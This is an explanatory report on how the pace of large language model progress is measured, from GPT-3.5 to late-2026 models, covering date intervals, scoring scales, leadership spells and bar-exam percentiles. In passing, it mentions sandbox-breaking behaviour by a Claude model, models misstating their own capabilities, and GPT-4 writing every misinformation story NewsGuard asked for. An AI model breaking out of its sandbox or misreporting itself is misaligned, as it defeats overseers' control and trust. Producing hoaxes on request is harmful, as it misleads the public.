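# The pace of improvement in large language models since GPT-3.5, and how it is measured

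## The models, how they are made and which dates to compare

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it can answer a question, write computer code or keep up a conversation. These models have improved quickly since 2022, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and built the chatbot ChatGPT on it. People disagree about how quickly, and much of the disagreement comes from measurement. People who compare the same two models arrive at different rates because they count from different dates, choose different tests or read the same test on different scales.

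Pace is the change in a stated measure of ability divided by a stated interval of time. Most of the argument is about the change in ability, but the interval also depends on which dates are compared. For the best-known comparison, between GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4, defensible choices of dates give intervals that differ by a factor of three and a half.

### How developers make a model

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole short word or part of a longer one. Training has two main stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text and code through the model and keeps adjusting it to predict the next token better. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the training data came from the public internet and licensed sources, and included both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. Pretraining produces a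 base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Its reply to a question may be far from what the user wanted, because many kinds of text can follow a question on the internet.

Post-training shapes how the pretrained model answers and works. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) first trained the model on sample conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a reward model, a second model that only scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the chatbot toward replies that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

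In 2023 OpenAI thought that GPT-4's abilities came mainly from pretraining. It wrote that RLHF did not improve exam results and, without active effort, made them worse. But post-training did help on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods. The base GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, but much better after post-training.

The balance between pretraining and post-training shifted in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Post-training had taught o1 to write out long working before answering. Until then, most developers used about 100 times as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) on pretraining as on post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The new techniques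 let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's worked example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI drew the tenfold figure from limited data and warns that it varies with the test, so it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

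Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. MMLU, a common one in 2023, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A rise from 50% right to 70% right on such a test is a gain of 20 percentage points. A frontier model is among the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now.

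### The line of models

From GPT-3 to the leaders of late 2026, when OpenAI's main rivals are Google and Anthropic, the line runs as follows.

| Model | Developer | Public date | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 28 May 2020 | Date of publication |
| GPT-3.5 (first models) | OpenAI | 15 March 2022 | On sale under the GPT-3 name |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | Chatbot built on GPT-3.5 |
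| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | Handles images and sound as well as text |
| o1 | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | Very large pretraining run |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | Smaller run, more post-training |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 28 October 2026 | Google's flagship |
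| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | OpenAI's flagship |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November 2026 | Cheaper and faster than Carbon |

Nobody outside OpenAI could have written the second row in March 2022, because the name GPT-3.5 surfaced only late that year. In March, OpenAI offered customers two models, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its model for programming. AIwire (2022), covering the launch of ChatGPT, described GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* now lists both models under GPT-3.5. Customers had therefore been using GPT-3.5 for about eight months before most of them learned its name.

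### One gain, three intervals

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days later. These were the first two language models many people tried. ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in "early 2022", according to OpenAI's launch post. The gap to GPT-4 is 364 days if measured from March 2022, when outsiders could first use GPT-3.5 models.

A third way to measure the gap between models is from the end of one training run to the end of the next. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release. In its March 2023 announcement of GPT-4, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago", or in about March 2022, which is consistent with the "early 2022" date for GPT-3.5. Because that date is imprecise, the gap between the two runs can only be estimated, at perhaps five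 to seven months.

Take an illustrative gain of 16 percentage points, from 70% right to 86% right, and divide it by each interval.

| Clock | Interval | Points per month | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to GPT-4 | 104 days | 4.7 | 56 |
| First GPT-3.5 models to GPT-4 | 364 days | 1.3 | 16 |
| End of training to end of training | about 6 months | 2.7 | 32 |

Every row uses the same models and the same test, yet the fastest rate is three and a half times the slowest. The top row also shows that a rate measured over a short interval extrapolates badly. At 4.7 points a month, a model scoring 86% would reach 100% in three months, and its projected score would then rise above the maximum.

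The three intervals differ because the delay between training and release varied. The time between two releases equals the time between the ends of the two training runs, plus the newer model's delay, minus the older one's. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it. If GPT-3.5 finished training in February 2022, six months before GPT-4, its delay was about one month to its first release and nine and a half months to ChatGPT. Six plus seven minus one gives the twelve months in the second row, and six plus seven minus nine and a half gives the three and a half months in the first. The 104 days between ChatGPT and GPT-4 are therefore short mainly because OpenAI was slow to turn GPT-3.5 into a chatbot, which makes them a poor measure of how fast anyone was improving models.

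The year from March 2022 is the fairest of the three intervals for comparing models the public could use. The half-year between training runs is closer to the technical work, but it leaves out years of preparation. OpenAI spent two years rebuilding a computing system and trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of it before training GPT-4, so the two runs were close together by design. GPT-4 was also incomplete in August 2022. OpenAI spent another six months on what it called aligning the model, brought in more than 50 outside experts to test it for dangerous or false answers, and distinguished an early version from the one it launched. On the company's internal tests of how well models avoided inventing facts in reply to open questions, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5.

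The "latest GPT-3.5" in that comparison was a recent version with more post-training than the model of March 2022. Dividing the gain by twelve months therefore combines the later version's score with the earlier model's date. The first GPT-3.5 models may well have scored lower, in which case the gain over the full year was larger than the published one.

### Version names and release counts

The steps between OpenAI's version numbers used to be roughly similar, but they no longer are, so the numbers can't stand in for release dates. By Epoch AI's account, each whole-number generation used around 100 times more training compute than the last until GPT-5, which very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released five months earlier. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was itself probably an attempt at a model to be named GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. OpenAI later gave that name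 to a smaller model with much more post-training, which it could finish sooner, at a time when Anthropic's models were better than its own at programming.

Small version steps are also irregular. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI fits for each model from results on more than 50 benchmarks. In data Epoch AI published in mid-2026, GPT-5 scores 150.0. GPT-5.1, released three months later, shows no measurable gain at 149.8, but GPT-5.2, released four weeks after that, scores 153.8. A single name can also cover several models. Developers who requested "gpt-4" from OpenAI's service in 2023 got whichever version the company then recommended, unless they specified a dated one. Epoch AI's table has separate entries for the GPT-4o versions of November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025.

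Release counts can mislead as a measure of pace, though companies themselves present them as speed. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, 11 months after Gemini 2, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told reporters that Gemini had set "quite a new pace" in releasing models, as Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025) reported. A year after the Gemini 3 launch, Neon became the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, by the count in The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. These two figures aren't comparable, because the 11 months is the gap between two generations and skips Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models Google released in between, while the count of four includes every member of one generation. Comparing them anyway would suggest a speed-up of more than 25 times.

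Many of these releases improve price more than ability. Google built Neon for frequent, complex tasks where Carbon would be too slow or too expensive, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). Google puts the saving at 32% per task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found about 17%, and The Free Press Journal reports that the firm considered the gain over Carbon small. Neon nonetheless replaced Argon less than two months after Google introduced that model on 1 October. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, ability and price again improve together. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and costs less than a third as much to run. The lower cost may matter more to customers, but a measure of ability alone leaves it out.

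Competition also affects release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Gemini 3. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had paused side projects and moved teams onto the company's models, which Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* describes as an urgent push to answer Google. Such a push can bring a release forward by weeks, but outsiders cannot tell from the date how much of that comes from faster research and how much from launching existing work earlier.

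### A year at the top, then seven weeks

Epoch AI counted how many days each model with a record ECI score held the lead before another model beat it. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 more models to take the lead up to June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and no later model has led for 100 days.

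| Model | Reached the top | Days there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

What once took the field a year now takes it seven weeks. This could be acceleration, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two other explanations for the same chart. GPT-4 may have been an outlier, so far ahead at launch that rivals needed a year to catch up. Competition has also become much fiercer since then, and jumps now come faster but are smaller.

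Shorter leads do not necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose the best available score rises by 12 points in a year. If two evenly spaced releases account for the whole rise, each leads for six months. If twelve do, each leads for one month, though the year's progress is the same. As more laboratories release models more often, leads get shorter whether or not scores are rising faster.

Some models have taken the lead by very small margins. GPT-5's 61 days in the lead ended on 7 October 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores 150.5 against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI's margin of error on either score is several points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, whether or not it is statistically significant. It says that requiring significance would make several leads moderately longer. The lead also sometimes passed between models from the same company, as it did with GPT-5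 and GPT-5 Pro. o1 took the lead directly from o1-mini, so OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days, about twice as long as either model did.

None of this brings any later lead up to GPT-4's 352 days, which remains unusually long however the leads are counted. Epoch AI cannot check whether an earlier model led for as long, because the public index has no scores for models released before 2023, but provisional estimates make that unlikely. Measuring pace from this sequence also requires knowing how much each new leader improved on the last, which a count of days at the top leaves out.

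### What laboratories have before the public does

All these dates are when models became public, but their abilities existed earlier. GPT-4 had finished its main training run at least three months before ChatGPT launched. While the public was getting to know GPT-3.5 as the state of the art, OpenAI already had a considerably better model. By the time GPT-4 was released in March 2023, OpenAI's staff had been using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming.

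The practice has continued, and by 2026 it had become harder to say what counts as a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partner organisations were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. In November Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone but blocks high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests, while Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks those blocks and is open only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Requests that Fable blocks go to older models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who asks Fable biology questions may therefore be partly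 measuring Opus 5, which came out earlier in the year.

Other systems become known only as points of comparison. Fable 5.2, working as a team of 1,000 copies, took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. Epoch AI's table of models includes a mathematical system from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026, and lists its access as "Unreleased".

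When measuring pace, the size of this lag matters less than whether it changes. If every model were released seven months after training, the intervals between models would be the same whichever date was used. If laboratories now hold models back for longer than they used to, release dates make progress look slower than it is, and if competition leads them to release models sooner, release dates make it look faster. OpenAI published both the date GPT-4 finished training and the date it was released, but for most of the models since, outsiders have only the release date.

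## What "40 percent better" means

The best-known figure for the change in ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 40%. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "scores 40% higher" than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal adversarial factuality evaluations, tests designed to draw out false answers. On its product page, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "40% more likely to produce factual responses" on internal evaluations.

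The word "better" comes from headlines such as Digital Trends' *GPT-4 claims to be 40% better at producing ‘factual responses’*. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported that the model was 40% more likely to return factual answers, but did not mention that the figure came from an internal test. Within a day or so of the launch, news reports were presenting a score on one set of hard questions as a claim about answers in general.

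### The same gain as 19 points

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the gain at 19 percentage points, on a test it describes in almost the same words as the announcement does. The system card's 19-point gain is for avoiding open-domain hallucinations, which are false claims about the world that a model presents as fact. The card also gives a 29-point gain for avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model that is supposed to stick to a given text adds something to it, such as a summary detail that isn't in the original article.

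A gain can be both 19 percentage points and 40%. If 19 points is 40% of the old score, the old score was 19 ÷ 0.40, or 47.5%, and the new one was 66.5%. OpenAI did not state either score, and the calculation is valid only if the 19-point and 40% figures describe the same test. Given rounding in the published figures, the old score could be anywhere from about 46% to 49%.

They probably describe the same test, since the wording matches and the closed-domain result fits badly. For 29 points to be a 40% gain, GPT-3.5 would have had to score 72.5% and GPT-4 more than 100%. Even with generous rounding, GPT-4 would have needed a nearly perfect score.

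On this reading, GPT-4 still got a third of the questions wrong, which few readers would guess from the phrase "40% more likely to produce factual responses".

### Four ways to express a gain

There are four common ways to express the change from an old score to a new one. In the table, p is the old score and q is the new one, both in percent. OpenAI published the MMLU scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the factuality scores are inferred.

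| Measure | Formula | MMLU, 70.0% to 86.4% | Factuality, 47.5% to 66.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | q − p | 16.4 points | 19 points |
| Relative gain | (q − p) ÷ p | 23% | 40% |
| Error reduction | (q − p) ÷ (100 − p) | 55% | 36% |
| Change in log-odds | ln(q ÷ (100 − q)) − ln(p ÷ (100 − p)) | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The first three rows express the same 16.4-point gain in different ways. Out of every 100 MMLU questions, GPT-4 answers 16.4 more questions correctly than GPT-3.5. That gain equals 23% of the 70 questions GPT-3.5 got right, and 55% of the 30 it got wrong.

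Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which are the number right divided by the number wrong. GPT-3.5 gets 70 right for every 30 wrong, or 2.33 to one, and GPT-4 gets 86.4 right for every 13.6 wrong, or 6.35 to one. The log-odds are therefore 0.85 and 1.85. The difference of 1.0 means that GPT-4's odds of a correct answer are about 2.7 times GPT-3.5's.

Whether GPT-4 improved more on MMLU or on factuality depends on the measure. Factuality shows the larger gain in percentage points and in relative terms, while MMLU shows the larger gain in errors removed and in log-odds. A writer can truthfully make the MMLU gain look big by reporting that GPT-4 makes fewer than half as many mistakes as GPT-3.5, or small by reporting that it gets 23% more answers right.

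OpenAI mixed two of these scales in one sentence of its product page, where it listed the 40% gain in factuality alongside an 82% drop in how likely GPT-4 is to answer requests for forbidden material. The scales differ because the 82% is a reduction in bad replies, while the 40% is an increase in good ones. Measured as a reduction in bad replies, the factuality gain would be about 36%.

### When to use which

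Percentage points show how many more questions a model gets right on a fixed test. Readers can understand them without a base figure and check them by subtracting one score from the other. They work best in the middle of the scale, because a model at 95% can gain at most five points, however much it improves.

Relative gain is useful when the old score is low and each success has value on its own. An agent that finishes 4% of the jobs a company gives it, up from 2%, does twice as much work. Near the top of the scale the measure stops being informative, since a model that starts at 70% can gain at most 43%. It also works poorly for multiple-choice tests, because random guessing earns points. On MMLU, which has four options per question, guessing scores 25%. If only points above that level count, GPT-3.5 has 45 and GPT-4 has 61.4, and the relative gain is 36% instead of 23%.

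Error reduction avoids the guessing problem. If each model either knows an answer or picks at random, correcting for lucky guesses multiplies both models' errors by the same factor, so the reduction is still 55%. It is the natural measure when mistakes cost money or do harm. If a firm pays someone to correct a chatbot's mistakes, raising accuracy by one point, from 98% to 99%, halves that work. Error reduction is less informative at low scores. The agent that went from 2% to 4% doubled its output but removed only 2% of its failures.

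Log-odds are used to compare gains from different starting scores. They treat right and wrong answers symmetrically and have no ceiling. A model that starts at 50% and gains one unit at a time goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so steady progress in log-odds looks like a slowdown in percentage points. But those steps may not be equally hard to achieve. Log-odds are also undefined for a perfect score, such as GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, because calculating the odds would require dividing by zero.

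The choice of measure matters most when someone extends a trend. The first GPT-3.5 models came out almost exactly a year before GPT-4, so the MMLU column can serve as a rough annual pace. If the next year had brought the same gain, another 16.4 points would have taken the score to 102.8%, and another 23% would have taken it to about 107%, both of which are impossible. Removing 55% of the remaining errors would have given 93.8%, and adding 1.0 in log-odds would have given 94.5%. Only these last two measures can describe a constant pace on a test where models are close to a perfect score.

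The same distortions appear in recent launch material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, against 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a relative gain of 129% and an error reduction of 28%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, the score rises from 83.0% to 97.6%, a relative gain of 18% and an error reduction of 86%. The improvement at office work is therefore about seven times the improvement at mathematics when measured by relative gain, but about a third of it when measured by error reduction.

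### What the 40% leaves out

The factuality test was internal to OpenAI. The company's technical report describes nine sets of questions, on subjects such as history, science, code and business. A model would score 100% if graders judged that all its answers agreed with an ideal human response. A chart in the report shows that GPT-4 beat three earlier versions of ChatGPT in every subject, but readers can't inspect the questions or repeat the grading.

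OpenAI also deliberately chose hard cases. For open-domain hallucinations, it collected real-world material flagged as non-factual and wrote correct versions where it could. This makes the test sensitive, but the 40% figure cannot apply to ordinary use. If GPT-3.5 answered 90% of everyday questions correctly, a 40% relative gain would put GPT-4 at an impossible 126%. A 36% reduction in errors would raise accuracy from 90% to 93.6%, a relative gain of only 4%.

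A test built from a model's past failures can also favour its successor. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, its original answers would score 0%, while the second model would score about 90%. OpenAI's test was much less lopsided, since the latest GPT-3.5 apparently got nearly half the questions right. But if the flagged material came from earlier OpenAI models, as seems likely, some of the 19 points may still be due to this selection.

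Part of the gain also came from training aimed at this skill. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Kahn that the model's size and the larger amount of pretraining data seemed to have helped. His colleague Ryan Lowe said the company had also trained GPT-4 on more examples of accurate question-answering, and on simulated conversations that GPT-4 generated. A model can improve much more at the skills its developer trains it for than at others.

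The figure does not measure general ability. OpenAI wrote that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation and became clear only on more complex tasks. In OpenAI's blind comparison of replies to 5,214 real prompts, people preferred GPT-4's reply 70.2% of the time. GPT-4 clearly won on this broader sample, but that result can't be converted into "40% better" either.

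### The NewsGuard test

Within about a week of GPT-4's launch, NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites for reliability, published a result that seemed to contradict OpenAI's. In January, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023, *Misinformation Monitor*) had tried to get ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to produce 100 false stories from NewsGuard's database, and it produced 80. In March, Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023, *Misinformation Monitor*) gave the same prompts to GPT-4, which produced all 100. GPT-4 added a disclaimer to 23 of its replies, compared with 51 for GPT-3.5.

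The analysts asked the chatbots to write falsehoods, such as a message for a Soviet-style 1980s campaign claiming that a US government laboratory had created HIV. GPT-3.5 refused and called the claim baseless, while GPT-4 wrote the message. The analysts also asked for an article about the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and told the chatbot to leave out any evidence against the conspiracy. They counted any reply that contained the false claim as misinformation, even if the chatbot went on to debunk it.

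OpenAI measured how often a model gives a true answer when the user wants one, while NewsGuard measured how often it writes a false claim when the user asks for one. A more capable model can do better on the first test and worse on the second, because writing a convincing hoax in someone else's voice takes background knowledge and close attention to instructions. GPT-4's hoaxes were generally more detailed and persuasive than GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 could therefore score 66.5% on OpenAI's test and still write a false claim for every NewsGuard prompt.

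NewsGuard's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim about disallowed content, since both concern what a model refuses to write. But the requests were different, and one kind of bad reply can become much rarer while another becomes more common. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* reported NewsGuard's result alongside the 40% claim without distinguishing what each one measured. It also noted that NewsGuard is backed by Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so the criticism hardly came from a rival.

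The result held with another set of prompts. In August 2023, NewsGuard drew a random sample of 100 false stories from its database, and GPT-4 produced 98 of them. Google's chatbot Bard produced 80.

### Factual accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Factual accuracy has not improved with every new model. On PersonQA, another internal OpenAI test, the small reasoning model o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, three times the rate of the older o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. One would expect some decline from a smaller, cheaper model, but o3, the larger model OpenAI launched alongside it in 2025, also did worse than o1.

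For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI reported a reduction in errors instead of an increase in correct answers. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives the share of incorrect claims as 9.6%, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, a reduction of 26%. By the measure used in 2023, GPT-5 was 3.8% more likely to make a correct claim. Error reduction is the better measure at these scores, but the drop from 40% to 26% doesn't show that progress slowed, because the 40% measured the increase in correct answers. GPT-4's error reduction was about 36%, on a different test.

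The measured improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. The error rate per claim is much lower, because one response makes many claims. If every response contained ten claims, each with an independent 9.6% chance of being wrong, 64% of responses would contain at least one error. At 12.9% per claim, 75% would. The error rate would then fall by 15% per response, compared with 26% per claim. OpenAI reported a 44% cut per response, but it counted only responses with a major error.

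By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing more detail about its method. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a grading model with web access checks answers to three sets of difficult prompts: typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. On all three sets, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT model it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by more than 60% on the high-stakes set and by about 30% on the other two. Without the underlying error rates, readers can't tell whether a 60% cut raised accuracy from, for example, 50% to 80% or from 95% to 98%.

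Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, released seven weeks later, made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on user-flagged conversations. The two results can't reliably be multiplied to show that errors fell by four-fifths in under two months. The August test used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol made for ChatGPT, which differs from the one in OpenAI's programming tools, and there is no evidence that the two tests used the same conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than those in normal use.

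The most widely repeated figure of 2026 is a drop in hallucination rate, which The Next Web (2026) reported as 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra. OpenAI lists those numbers under alignment, as an "internal hallucination benchmark". In the same announcement, it says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is almost exactly the ratio between the two rates. The benchmark therefore probably measures false claims about what the model can do, such as which tools it has, rather than about the world.

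Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that during launch week OpenAI also changed the error rates to 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol, then changed them back. The revision reduced Astra's lead from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points but increased its relative error reduction from 66% to 79%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as Astra's entire reported error rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not give the number of test items.

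All of these figures from 2025 and 2026 are OpenAI's own. Outsiders can at least repeat HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers for doctors and other clinicians, although its scores depend on more than accuracy. After correcting a faulty set-up, OpenAI put Astra at 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. OpenAI lowers the scores of long answers because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. That adjustment takes 3.6 points off Sol's raw score, nearly as much as Astra's 4.2-point lead.

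## Test scores, human percentiles and full marks

A benchmark score is the share of questions a model gets right under a particular set-up. The set-up, which includes the wording of the request, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, can change the result by several points. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini scores about 60% on the leaderboard run by the test's developers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* gives a score of 65%, with more tools and nearly the same problems.

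A human percentile is the share of a group of people who scored lower than the model, so it depends partly on who is in the group. It is also imprecise when an exam has only a few grades. GPT-4 got the top grade, 5, on the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American school students take for university credit. Because 15% of students get a 5, that grade covers the 85th to 100th percentiles. OpenAI charted the lower end of this range, as it did for other exams.

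### Where GPT-4 improved and where it did not

OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same exams and benchmarks. The results below are a selection, with OpenAI's percentiles in brackets.

| Test | Subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | Law | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT | Law school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| AP Calculus BC | School mathematics | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
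| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| AMC 12 | Competition mathematics | 30 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| AMC 10 | Competition mathematics, younger students | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |
| GRE Writing | Graduate school admission | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
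| AP English Language | Essays and reading | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | Essays and reading | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 comfortably passed the bar exam, which GPT-3.5 had failed. It also correctly answered four-fifths of the GSM8K questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, though OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice questions in GPT-4's training data. Over the same year, scores on the two English exams did not improve, although there was plenty of room for them to do so.

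The drop in the AMC 10 score amounts to a single question. The exam has 25 questions, with 6 points for a right answer and 1.5 for a blank. A student who handed in a blank paper would get 37.5 points, more than either model, and one who guessed at random would average 30. Neither model could do this kind of mathematics, and the test was too hard to show which was better. The Codeforces ratings have a similar problem, because in about half of OpenAI's simulated contests the model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero. The rise from 260 to 392 is therefore a change between two very poor results.

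Any single figure for the improvement therefore depends on which tests go into it. The average gain is 27 percentage points on GSM8K and HumanEval, but 8 on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, another test of common sense. Both averages are correct, but nobody has a complete list of the things a language model might do from which to draw a fair sample. The pattern also changes over time. A figure based on the AMC 10 would have shown no progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but models have since become extremely good at competition mathematics. The best score that Epoch AI lists on a mock version of the AIME, a harder exam for the strongest AMC students, is now 100%.

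### The bar exam

The best-known of these results is the jump of 80 percentile points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in most American states. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. The most common pass mark is 270, so GPT-4's score of 298 would have passed in most places, while GPT-3.5's 213 was far too low.

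OpenAI did not explain how it had arrived at the 90th percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the basis of the claim. The researchers who ran the simulated exam for OpenAI said in a footnote that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. The closest match Martínez found, a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam, puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

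Most graduates take the bar exam in July, and most February candidates are retaking it after failing. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score, converted to the 400-point scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the latest July chart available, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% nationally. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time. No published table gives their scores, so he assumed that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which takes only a mean and a standard deviation to describe. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essays to match, which makes the mean for the whole exam 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass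 mark and pass rate:

standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which the share of candidates equals the observed failure rate. His tables imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, he removed everyone below 270, or about 31% of first-time candidates. Of the 69% who remain, 31 percentage points scored below GPT-4, and 31 ÷ 69 is 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is what his table shows for a score of 300.)

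| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 scores 298 in every row, 85 points above GPT-3.5, but its lead ranges from 45 to 88 percentile points. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers reject the 68th-percentile conclusion. Still, "the top 10% of test takers" suggests candidates in general, and a sitting made up mostly of people who have already failed doesn't represent them well. OpenAI had also called its percentiles conservative.

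Percentiles would be an awkward measure of pace even if everyone agreed on the comparison group. Most people's scores are close to the mean, so a model moving through the middle of the range overtakes many people at once. GPT-4's 85-point gain took it past 60% of first-time candidates. A second 85-point gain, to 383, would take it past only the remaining 38%, and a third would exceed the maximum score.

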